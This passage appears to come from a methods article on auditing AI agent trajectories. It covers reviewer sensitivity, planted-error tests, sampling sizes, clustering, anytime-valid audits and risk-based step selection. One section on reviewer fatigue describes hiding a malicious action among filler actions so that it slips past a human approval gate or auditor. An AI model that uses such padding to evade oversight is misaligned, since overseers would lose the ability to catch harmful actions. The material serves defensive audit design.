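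The 85% is too high because it leaves out problems that both monitors and auditors overlooked. If the auditors found only half of what the monitors had missed, the monitors missed 152 problems instead of 76, and their sensitivity was 74%. The auditors also counted only major violations, so some of the 298 may have been minor problems they would never have recorded, and removing those lowers the estimate further. If the 298 really were repairs, the monitors' true sensitivity lies between 64% and 85%, unless the auditors overlooked more than two thirds of what the monitors had missed.

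The bottom row of monitors' results is easier to interpret because repairs hardly affect it, since sites seldom fix what nobody has pointed out. Of the 970 cases in which monitors had found nothing, auditors found a problem in 76, so at least 7.8% of the cases that monitors passed had a problem. A team auditing an agent can calculate the same kind of minimum by having someone reread steps that a first reader passed.

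### Why overlapping readings must be independent

The overlap between two readers' lists of faults gives a standard estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one reader finds *n*₁ faults, another finds *n*₂, and *m* faults are on both lists. If the readers work independently, the first reader should catch the same share of the faults the second reader found as of all faults. That share is *m*/*n*₂, which estimates the first reader's sensitivity. The estimated total number of faults is then *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next.

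Applied to ADAMON, the formula gives 432 × 210/134 = 677 consent problems, 169 of which nobody found. That estimate is unusable because the two readings weren't independent. A problem that a monitor had found was less likely to still be there when the auditor looked, which shrank the overlap and inflated the estimated total.

An estimate from two people reading an agent's trajectory is more likely to err in the other direction, because some faults are easy for everyone to catch and some are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 100 faults, and each reader catches 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each reader finds 50 faults, and on average 41 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 82% and a total of 61 faults, when the true values are 50% and 100. The estimate is this far off even though the readers worked separately, because the formula also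 requires their *misses* to be unrelated.

### How well people check an agent's work

The studies that come closest to measuring this for AI agents date from 2026, and each measures something a little different from reviewer sensitivity.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled what the agent delivered, so that each participant got two correct programs, two that visibly failed the automatic checks, and two that passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke a less obvious requirement. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

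Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had missed the defect as when they had fixed it, so asking reviewers how sure they are can't replace testing them. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were also informative, at least when Dissanayake and colleagues compared tasks done by the same person. People who caught one defect and missed the other usually said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

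Success varied widely, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, although those two groups had only six and seven members. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. A single value of *s* is therefore a simplification, because a team with a respectable average sensitivity may still miss almost every fault of the type that would hurt it most.

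The 39% doesn't transfer directly to trajectory audits. Participants judged finished code, not a log of steps, and anyone who noticed a defect but failed to repair it counted as having missed it. Because of these differences, log readers could do better or worse. Participants probably did better because two thirds of the agent's programs were faulty, and people who keep finding faults have reason to stay alert. The order of the tasks hints at this. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure rests on six people, and across all task orders an earlier visible failure made no difference. But if alertness does fade after a single good result, someone reading 300 mostly sound steps would probably miss more of the errors.

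In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) took excerpts from the logs of ten real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each, asking what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people answered five questions using the ordinary text log and five using a diagram of the steps that the researchers had designed. With the text log they got 76% right and took 99.7 seconds per question. With the diagram they got 95% right and took 44.0 seconds, which works out to nearly three times as many correct answers per hour. If that gain carried over to auditing, a better display would do more for a review budget than doubling the staff. But both percentages are higher than a reviewer should expect in practice, because people asked about an error know that there is one, and they can get some answers right by guessing. If each question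 had four options, a score of 76% would mean that people knew about 68% of the answers.

Agreement between readers is easier to obtain, and people often mistake it for accuracy. In *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026), a reviewer judged 946 answers that language models had compiled from web searches, using the pages the models cited. A second reviewer independently judged 172 of them and agreed on 160, or 93%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is good, but it covers only finished answers, which a reader can check against the cited pages, and not the steps that led to them.

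When faults are rare, raw agreement can be almost meaningless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are faulty and two readers each find half of them, independently and without false alarms. On average, they find 5 faults in common, and each finds 5 that the other misses. They agree on 990 steps, or 99%, even though each misses half the faults. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a better measure and comes to about 0.5.

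Similar caution applies to the manual audit in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). The paper presents 12,536 artificial trajectories, many of which contain a prompt injection, meaning an attacker's instruction hidden in text that the agent reads. Every step has a label, such as "benign" or "hijacked". Readers checked 1,200 trajectories in full and counted one as correct only if every label was right. They judged 99.6% correct, which leaves about five with an error. That figure reflects only the errors they noticed. If they overlooked half of the wrong labels, the true figure is 99.2%. *AgentDrift* reports no measure of agreement between readers, which would help to estimate how many errors they missed. The readers could also see the labels while checking them, and the trajectories had only 3 to 11 steps.

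When they tried automatic checking, the language model that had written the trajectories also reviewed them, and it rejected 1,494 of 1,500 legitimate runs that merely looked suspicious. A reviewer who flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless, so any test of reviewers should count false alarms as well.

### Tired reviewers and the limits of escalation

So far *s* has been a constant, as if the three-hundredth step got the same attention as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores what happens if it doesn't. The setting is an approval gate, where a program scores each action an agent proposes and either lets it through or escalates it to a person. The simulated reviewer's reliability depends on *ℓ*, the number of actions they have reviewed so far:

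*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)), with *r*_min = 0.2

Turan ran 125 actions through a model at different escalation rates. In the model, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* actions, where *C* is their capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action, to a floor of 20% after forty more. The fewest dangerous actions get through at an intermediate escalation rate, because escalating too little lets some pass without review and escalating too much wears the reviewer out.

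| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No person took part in this simulation. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and says the peak follows from it. The best shares to escalate also depend on the test set, which is full of hard cases. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions, about two thirds, as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, so it's unsurprising that the best policy escalates a similar share. Ordinary agent work, with perhaps one faulty step in fifty, would have a different optimum, so 64% is not a good general target.

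The model also doesn't imply that auditors should read less. At an approval gate, actions arrive in the order the agent proposes them, so a harmless one early in the queue uses up attention that a dangerous one needs later. An auditor who reads after the run can choose the order. If the steps are a random sample, every extra step adds to the expected number of faults found, though by less and less, because reliability never drops below 20%. With a capacity of 25, the second batch of 65 steps would yield roughly a quarter as many faults as the first. This supports reading the most important steps first, while the reviewer is fresh. The formula doesn't include recovery, so it can't be used to work out how long a reviewer should rest.

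An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. In another of Turan's simulations, with a capacity of 25, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless filler actions. When the gate escalates 88% of routine actions, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time with 50 filler actions. When it escalates 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 filler actions. An attacker could similarly get past an auditor by padding a trajectory with routine steps.

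This work did not measure how quickly real people tire of reading agent logs, and over short sessions they may even improve. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing how those three programs performed, 51% in the last three. Practice alone may explain the gain, because everyone received this feedback. But the gain suggests that reviewers benefit from learning what they missed, which they can only do if someone tests them.

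### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct test is to plant errors. A tester copies finished trajectories, introduces faults into the copies, mixes them with the normal review work and counts how many of the faults the reviewers report. If they report 35 of 50, their estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 81%. Because the tester knows every planted fault, the test doesn't require a second reader or assumptions about independence. The copies have to stay out of the real records, and the reviewers should see the answers afterwards.

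Such a test measures sensitivity to planted faults, which may be easier to spot than real ones. Planted faults tend to resemble each other. In Pinjari and Saint-Germain's dataset, 28.9% of the texts containing an attack include an address at the same made-up domain. A reviewer who noticed that could score well on those cases without understanding the trajectories.

An inserted fault can also be easy to spot because it doesn't fit the steps that follow. If a tester changes the date format at step 12 and leaves the rest alone, the later steps will contradict it, whereas a real misreading would have carried through to the final total. A better method is to change step 12 and let the agent continue from there. Pinjari and Saint-Germain mention an earlier dataset, TracerTraj-2.5K, which was built by replaying altered runs and using a program to insert faults, so that the wrong step was known.

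The test is also limited because testers plant only the faults they can think of, and reviewers have often thought of the same ones. Omissions are easy to forget, but a tester can plant one by removing a required action, such as a test run, and letting the agent continue without it. Choosing how many faults to plant is harder. If a fifth of the steps contain them, reviewers will read more suspiciously than usual, and the measured catch rate will be too high. Planting them in only one step in a thousand keeps the reading realistic, but the test then takes months.

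### Blind second readings

A blind second reading uses the faults that agents really make. A second reader checks a random sample of the steps the first reader has read, including those the first reader passed, without seeing the first reader's verdicts. A third person settles the disagreements. Among the faults that the second reader found and the third person confirmed, the share that the first reader had also flagged estimates the first reader's sensitivity. Liu and colleagues used a similar form of blinding with their main reviewer, who saw the automatic verdicts only after the human labels were final.

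ADAMON's consent figures show what happens if someone repairs errors before the second reading. Before anyone fixes anything, the team should therefore save a copy of the trajectory and of the files the agent worked on. The second reader needs to work from that copy.

Even then, the estimate will usually be too high, for the reason the easy and hard faults illustrated. Readers with the same training who look at the same log will miss many of the same errors. Their misses will overlap less if the second reader has something the first lacked, such as the actual files or more time. The second reading then no longer resembles routine work, but that doesn't matter when its only purpose is to test the first.

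Skipping the third person pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are faulty, and the second reader finds 14 of them but also wrongly flags 10 sound steps. A first reader with 70% sensitivity flags about 10 of the 14 and perhaps none of the false alarms. Counting all 24 flags as real errors gives an estimated sensitivity of 10/24, or 42%. Because sound steps far outnumber faulty ones, even a careful second reader can produce enough false alarms to distort the estimate.

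Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an error. When Liu and colleagues had an automatic procedure mark search steps whose content was related to a wrong answer, it flagged 349. A separate audit of the steps, which asked whether the agent had committed itself to an error there, flagged none. A team can't measure sensitivity until it has chosen between definitions like these. Reviewers can also disagree about where an error is. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace 88 failed runs back to the step where the error entered. In 37 of them, it chose an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as the decisive mistake. Both can be right, since one error may enter early and become decisive later. But a team that matches findings by step number would count two errors and conclude that each reviewer had missed one.

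Planted errors and second readings can each give a misleading estimate of how many errors reviewers miss, but for different reasons, so it's worth comparing their results. If reviewers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones that a second reader finds and a third person confirms, the planted errors are probably too easy. The share of all real errors that reviewers catch may be even lower than 60%, because the second reader will have missed some of the errors they missed.

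## How many steps must be read

How many steps a team has to read depends on what it wants to know, which a rule such as "read 5% of all steps" doesn't take into account. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong and reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they read 149 steps drawn at random from many runs, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. To estimate the fault rate to within a fifth of its value, they need about 4,700 steps. To have a 95% chance of catching the only faulty step in one run, they have to read 95% of that run.

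### Whether one run is clean

Suppose a run has 200 steps and one of them is faulty. A reviewer who reads 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of reading the faulty one. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the faults they read, the chance of catching it falls to 7%. In general, the chance is *sn*/*N*, where *N* is the number of steps in the run, *n* is the number the reviewer reads and *s* is the reviewer's sensitivity. To have a 95% chance, a reviewer who recognises every fault they read must read 190 steps. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.7 has only a 70% chance even after reading all 200.

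Runs with more faults are easier to catch. If ten of the 200 steps are faulty, a perfect reviewer needs to read only 51 steps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the team doesn't know in advance how many faults a run contains, and a single fault may be as serious as deleting the database.

Sampling therefore cannot certify a single run. Epidemiologists face the same limit when declaring a herd free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every individual.

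Reading every step takes a long time. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each went through 20 complete runs of research agents, with about 155 actions and 286 claims per run. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 75 to 150 minutes per run. A team that has to vouch for one particular run must either spend that time or check the outcome another way, for example by comparing the files the agent left behind with what the user asked for.

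### Whether a fault keeps coming back

Sampling works much better for faults that recur, such as an agent's habit of carrying on after a command has failed. If a share *p* of all steps has the fault, each randomly chosen step reveals it with probability *ps*. The chance that *n* independent steps all fail to reveal it is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the number of steps for a 95% chance of detection:

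*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ps*)

| Share of steps with the fault | Steps to read at sensitivity 1 | Steps to read at sensitivity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests that use prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 such prompts, would almost certainly expose a harm that occurs in 1% of answers. If the harm occurs in 0.1% of answers, the test has a 59% chance of exposing nothing. A clean result also does little to distinguish between low rates. If a team initially thinks rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely, 520 harmless answers lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

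The formula works for any unit that an auditor can draw at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question researchers at AI companies about their AI-assisted work, to find out whether anyone understands it. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. When failures are rare, the paper advises auditors to choose projects that show signs of risk, because each audit involves preparation and a long meeting.

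The formula also assumes that someone confirms every fault a reviewer reports. A reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would raise about four false alarms in 427 steps, even if every step were sound. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes how veterinarians handle this with a cut-point, a number of positive tests that a healthy herd would rarely exceed. For an agent, rechecking a handful of flagged steps is probably less work than using a cut-point.

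### What a clean sample proves

A team that has read *n* steps and found no faults can use the formula in reverse to find which fault rates are still plausible. For a perfect reviewer and a small fault rate *p*, the chance of finding no faults is close to *e*^(−*np*). This equals 5% when *np* is about 3, so the upper 95% limit for the fault rate is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

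If reviewers read 300 steps and find no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is 3/300, or 1%. If they catch only 70% of faults, the limit rises to 3/(300 × 0.7), or 1.4%. The 3 in these calculations becomes 4.7 if reviewers find one fault and 6.3 if they find two. One fault in 300 steps is therefore compatible with a fault rate of up to 1.6%, even if reviewers miss nothing.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, the method would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular agent's rate is below 1% also depends on what the team already knew about the agent.

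### Why the number of steps hardly matters

An agent that takes many steps doesn't need a much larger sample than one that takes few. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of steps, a reviewer who never misses a fault must read 277 randomly chosen steps out of 2,000, 296 out of 20,000 or 298 out of 200,000. Each random draw has a 1% chance of hitting the fault, regardless of the total. The total matters only when the sample is a large share of it, because reviewers don't draw the same step twice.

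Veterinary practice follows this logic. *Classical Scrapie Did Not Re-occur in Goats After Cleaning and Disinfection* describes a farm with more than 2,000 goats. The researchers wanted a 95% chance of detecting scrapie, a fatal brain disease, if 1% of the animals had it, and calculated that they had to test 280. With a test that catches about 97% of infected animals, they would have had to test 307 in an unlimited herd.

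The single run looks like an exception because its number of faults stays at one, so the fault rate falls as the run gets longer. One faulty step in 200 is a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the formula gives a sample size of 598 steps, almost three times as many as the run has.

A fixed percentage is therefore a poor target. Reading 5% of 2,000 steps means reading 100, which gives a 64% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of steps. But reading 5% of 200,000 steps means reading 10,000, far more than needed to detect the same fault.

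### What share of steps is faulty

Estimating a rate takes more reading than detecting a fault, because one example isn't enough. For a perfect reviewer, the usual formula for the sample size is *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the acceptable error on either side. In Stevenson's example, a vet who expects about 15% of cattle to have brucellosis antibodies, and wants an estimate within three percentage points, has to test 545 animals.

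The rarer a fault is, the more steps a team must read to estimate its rate with the same relative precision. If the fault rate is 2%, estimating it to within 0.4 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 4,706 steps, and estimating it to within one point takes 753. Finding six faults in 300 steps gives an estimate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If reviewers miss some faults, the team has to divide the observed rate by the reviewers' sensitivity, which is the share of faults they catch. An observed rate of 2% at a sensitivity of 0.7 means a true rate of about 2.9%.

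Comparing two versions of an agent is even harder. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 trials per version, or 4,700 if the test should also be able to detect a change for the worse.

The sample also has to represent the steps the team cares about. Suppose half of an agent's runs have 50 steps, of which 1% are faulty, and the other half have 300 steps, of which 4% are faulty. A team that picks one random step from every run will find faults in about 2.5% of the steps it picks, although 3.6% of all steps are faulty, because a step in a short run is more likely to be picked than a step in a long one. The team can correct for this by weighting each sampled step by the length of its run.

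Short runs can also be a poor guide to the same steps in longer runs. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a language model 100 chains of simple calculations, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model made no error in those 24 steps in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a second experiment, among runs that were still correct after step 18, 1.8% went wrong in the next six steps if the chain ended at step 24, and 13.4% if it went on to step 48. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The task is artificial, but the results are a good reason not to apply a fault rate from an agent's short jobs to its long ones.

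### Steps from the same run resemble each other

The calculations so far treat each step as independent evidence. But if one step in a run is faulty, the others are more likely to be faulty too.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation that lies between runs and not within them. At *ρ* = 0, steps from one run are no more alike than steps from different runs. At *ρ* = 1, one step tells the reviewer everything about the rest of its run. If a reviewer reads *m* steps from each run, the variance of the estimated fault rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

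*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose reviewers read 300 steps from 15 runs, 20 from each, and *ρ* is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 300 steps give about as much information as 154 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so here they are 40% wider.

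| How reviewers draw 300 steps | Worth in independent steps, *ρ* = 0.05 | Worth in independent steps, *ρ* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step from each of 300 runs | 300 | 300 |
| 5 steps from each of 60 runs | 250 | 188 |
| 20 steps from each of 15 runs | 154 | 78 |
| All 300 steps of one run | 19 | 7 |

Reading more steps from the same runs soon adds little information about the agent's fault rate. If each of the 15 runs has 300 steps and reviewers read all 4,500, they learn about as much as they would from 282 independent steps at *ρ* = 0.05. They read fifteen times as many steps but get less than twice as much information.

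Clustering also makes a false clean result more likely. The design effect gives only a rough idea of how much, so Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets the fault rate vary between clusters. With a fault in 1% of steps and *ρ* = 0.05, this model gives a 12% chance that 20 steps from each of 15 runs are all clean. For one step from each of 300 runs, the chance is 5%. Using 154 steps in the simple formula would give 21%, which is too high.

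Published values of *ρ* vary too widely to supply the right one for a particular agent. For non-infectious diseases in herds, Stevenson gives a typical range of 0 to 0.05. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports correlations between sessions in the same software repository of 0.155 for divergence, 0.082 for omission and 0.153 for repair. These figures are for whole sessions, not steps, but they suggest that a sample should be spread over projects as well as runs. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected five answers to each of 120 prompts from each of four language models. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones.

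Repeating a task has the same drawback. Zhao cites an analysis of test results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. When an agent attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Ten runs of one task therefore provide less information than one run of each of ten tasks.

Trial researchers face this problem with patients at the same hospital. When they planned ADAMON, Brosteanu and colleagues assumed 10 to 30 patients per site and a correlation *ρ* between 0.033 and 0.09. The design effect would then lie between 1.3 and 3.6, so in the worst case the 3,200 patients they hoped for would have provided as much information as fewer than 900 independent patients. They admit that they had little evidence for these assumptions, which turned out to be inaccurate. Sites differed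 less than expected, with a variance of 0.41 on the logit scale instead of 0.6 to 1. But faults were far more common than the 5 to 10% of patients they had planned for, and *ρ* also depends on the fault rate. By a rough calculation, the variation they found corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.03 if 7% of patients have a fault and about 0.09 if 60% do. An audit team should likewise recalculate *ρ* once it has its own results.

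Ignoring clusters can make equally good systems look different. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. They wrongly declared at least one system better than another in 18.8% of the simulations when they treated the tasks as independent, and in 3.5% when they accounted for clustering by repository.

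### Scattered steps or whole runs

Estimating a fault rate takes far fewer steps if they are scattered across runs than if whole runs are read. Stevenson gives the example of a survey of donated cooking stoves, in which interviewers visit every household in the villages they select. With 75 households per village and a correlation of 0.20 between households in the same village, they need 96 villages, or 7,200 households. They would need only 451 households if they could pick them at random across the province. Clusters of unequal size require a larger sample. In the same example, realistic variation in village size raises the number of villages to 115.

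Surveyors accept this loss because travel costs money. An auditor has to spend time on each run finding out what the agent was supposed to do before judging any step. Suppose this takes *a* minutes per run, and each step then takes *t* minutes. The most informative number of steps per run is about √((*a*/*t*)(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*). With ten minutes per run, one minute per step and *ρ* = 0.05, that is 14 steps. In twenty hours, a reviewer could read 14 steps from each of 50 runs, which would be as informative as 424 independent steps. Reading one step per run would cover only 109 steps in the same time, because the reviewer would spend most of it learning what each agent was supposed to do. Reading whole runs of 300 steps would cover fewer than four runs, equivalent to about 73 independent steps. These times are invented, but the best plan for estimating a rate will often be to read a modest number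 of steps from many runs.

Some errors, however, cannot be seen in any single step. The reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) read failed runs of agents that use websites and gave each run a main cause of failure, such as scrolling back and forth, circling between pages, repeating the same search or leaving a form unfinished. Scrolling down once is not an error, so a reviewer who draws that step at random will rightly pass it. The reviewers also recorded whether the agent had already finished the task before it stopped, which requires knowledge of the whole run.

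To find such patterns, a team can use the detection table with runs in place of steps. A perfect reviewer has to read 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a pattern that affects 5% of all runs, which takes 74 to 148 hours at 75 to 150 minutes per run. For the same chance of seeing a pattern that affects a quarter of all runs, the reviewer has to read only 11, which most teams can manage.

For one check on web-search agents, Liu and colleagues drew 50 tasks at random and read all 2,642 rounds of 100 runs on those tasks. For a separate check of final answers, they calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, each with all its answers. An audit team can resample whole runs or projects in the same way, which keeps related records together and does not require estimating *ρ*.

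ADAMON's auditors normally read every patient's file, which took about 2.6 hours per patient. At sites with more than 45 patients, they read a random sample instead so that no audit lasted longer than five days. A team can limit its reading of very long agent runs in the same way, as long as it records each step's probability of being sampled.

### Stopping when the results look good

The sample sizes above assume that the team decides in advance how much to read. If the team watches the results come in and stops early when they are favorable, almost any agent can look good.

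Suppose an agent has a fault in 1% of its steps, and the team requires 299 clean steps before approving it. With a single attempt, the agent passes about 5% of the time, as intended. But if the team explains away every fault it finds and restarts the count, the agent is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,900 steps on average, even though its fault rate hasn't changed.

Confidence intervals have a similar weakness. A 95% interval misses the true value in 5% of samples, and recalculating it as the sample grows gives it more chances to miss. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) makes this point about developers who test an updated model. If they repeat an ordinary test as human labels arrive and stop at the first significant result, they will report nonexistent differences too often.

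A method is anytime-valid if its error rate holds no matter when the user stops. Many such methods work like a bet. The team starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim it hopes to refute, such as that reviewers would find a fault in at least 1% of steps. It might multiply its capital by 0.998/0.99 after each clean step and by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 after each fault. If the claim is true, the capital doesn't grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property to let auditors choose new test cases as they go and stop when they like.

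With these bets, the team can reject the claim after 373 clean steps. Each fault adds about 200 clean steps to that number, but the team doesn't have to start again or set the sample size beforehand. If no faults are found, a plan with a fixed sample size needs only 299 steps, so being able to stop at any time requires 74 more.

### An audit that can stop at any time

Ameur and colleagues combine random audits with an anytime-valid interval for an agent's success rate. An automatic judge grades every run, people check some of them, and the human labels correct the judge's verdicts. The procedure has five main steps:

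1. The team fixes the agent and the population of tasks, and sets a minimum probability with which any run can come up for human review.
2. It sets aside some of the runs for a pilot audit, draws from them at random with known probabilities, and has people judge the runs it has drawn.
3. The pilot shows which kinds of run have the least predictable outcomes. Among the remaining runs, the team gives these a higher chance of review and never lets any run fall below the minimum.
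4. After every run, whether or not a person has read it, the team updates the interval. It may use earlier results to choose the review probabilities, but not the human label of the run it is about to draw.
5. The team can look at the interval as often as it likes and stop when it is narrow enough. If it compares several agents, it divides the permitted error among them.

The interval comes from betting against every possible success rate at once. After each run, the capital against a candidate rate *θ* is multiplied by 1 ± *λW*, where *W* is the corrected outcome minus *θ* and *λ* is the size of the bet. The 95% interval contains the candidate rates against which the capital is still below 20. Each bet has to be smaller than the minimum review probability, or a single surprising result could push the capital below zero. A very low minimum reduces reading at first, but it requires smaller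 bets, so the interval narrows more slowly.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of 3,000 runs each and checked the intervals after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. The anytime-valid intervals did so in 99.5%, which is more cautious than necessary, and they ended up wider on average. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a related scheme with several automatic judges, where the user sets targets for the share of items that humans review and the width of the interval.

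The guarantee holds when the agent doesn't change and the team draws tasks independently. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the team has to start a new interval. The method doesn't cover clustered tasks or draws without replacement from a small set. Ameur and colleagues tested it mainly on partly artificial data, without live judges.

Their unit is the whole run, which either succeeds or fails. A team that reads several steps from each run can't simply treat every step as a new bet, because the steps depend on one another. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read financial charts, therefore bets once per episode, on the episode's average score. An auditor could likewise treat each run's share of faulty steps as one observation. The resulting interval would describe the average run, and the share of faulty steps overall could be higher if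 long runs have a larger share of them.

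## Choosing steps by the harm an error would do

A random sample gives a spelling correction and a bank transfer the same chance of selection. That works for estimating how often an agent goes wrong, but a team that wants to prevent damage should read the transfer first. Trial organisers routinely make this kind of choice before they have any data.

### How trials decide which data are critical

Sponsors start with the ways a trial could harm its patients or reach a wrong result. According to *Beyond Compliance*, an article on the current international guideline, they identify the critical data and processes, judge each risk by its severity and likelihood, and then decide which risks to reduce and which to accept.

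Consent, eligibility, the main outcome and serious adverse events are usually on the list. Treating people without their consent violates their rights, and a patient who doesn't qualify may be at special risk from the drug. An error in the main outcome can change the trial's conclusion, and an unreported harm can endanger later patients. Monitors need the list by their first visit. Writing it early also removes the temptation to declare the messiest values unimportant after seeing the data.

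FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) cited a growing consensus that focusing on the most critical data and processes protects patients and quality better than routine visits and full verification. It also acknowledged that companies still visited every site, typically every four to eight weeks, partly because they believed the FDA preferred full verification.

Kondo, Kamiyoshihara and colleagues (2021) tried this in a one-year diabetes trial with 67 patients at 11 sites, described in *Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan*. They classed adverse events, the main outcome and consent as high-risk data, secondary outcomes as medium-risk, and everything else as low-risk. At some sites, monitors visited about once a month and checked everything. At others, which the sponsor or the monitors already knew and considered low-risk, the monitors switched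 to visiting every three months. There they checked all of one patient's data, and for the other patients mainly consent, eligibility and the records of serious events. After the last patient's final visit, the monitors checked everything they had skipped.

That late check led to no corrections in the high-risk data. Total corrections were similar, at 24.3 per patient at the fully checked sites and 21.8 at the partly checked ones. Kondo and colleagues report a 30% reduction in on-site time, but their averages of 11.99 and 9.67 hours per patient who completed the trial differ by only 19%.

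The result is encouraging but weak. The partly checked sites were not chosen at random and already had a good reputation. One of them developed a critical problem, which central monitoring and the monthly site assessments revealed, and it went back to full checking. If its data were then counted with those of the fully checked sites, the switch itself helped keep the partly checked group free of critical errors. The trial was also small. If half of the patients were at partly checked sites, finding no critical errors among them would still be compatible with a rate of about 9% of patients.

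On-site monitoring led to corrections in 2.5% of all values, but copying errors and missing entries accounted for only 0.8 percentage points of that. The rest had other causes, such as a misunderstood protocol or a mistake in the patient's file itself, which monitors can't find by comparing the recorded value with the file. Likewise, a reviewer checking an agent's payment should ask whether the task called for it, as well as whether the log matches the bank statement.

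### The agent's counterpart to critical data

For an agent, the obvious candidates for auditing are payments, deletions, messages, changes in permissions and published code. Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three factors for deciding how much checking an agent needs: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes are high if the agent handles sensitive personal data or can alter critical code, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text. Reversibility is lowest for financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages, and higher for work in a test environment. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. Stakes and reversibility can be used to rank individual steps. Affordances describe the whole agent, so they help more with deciding which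 agents to audit closely. The report's examples are illustrative, and its tables give no thresholds.

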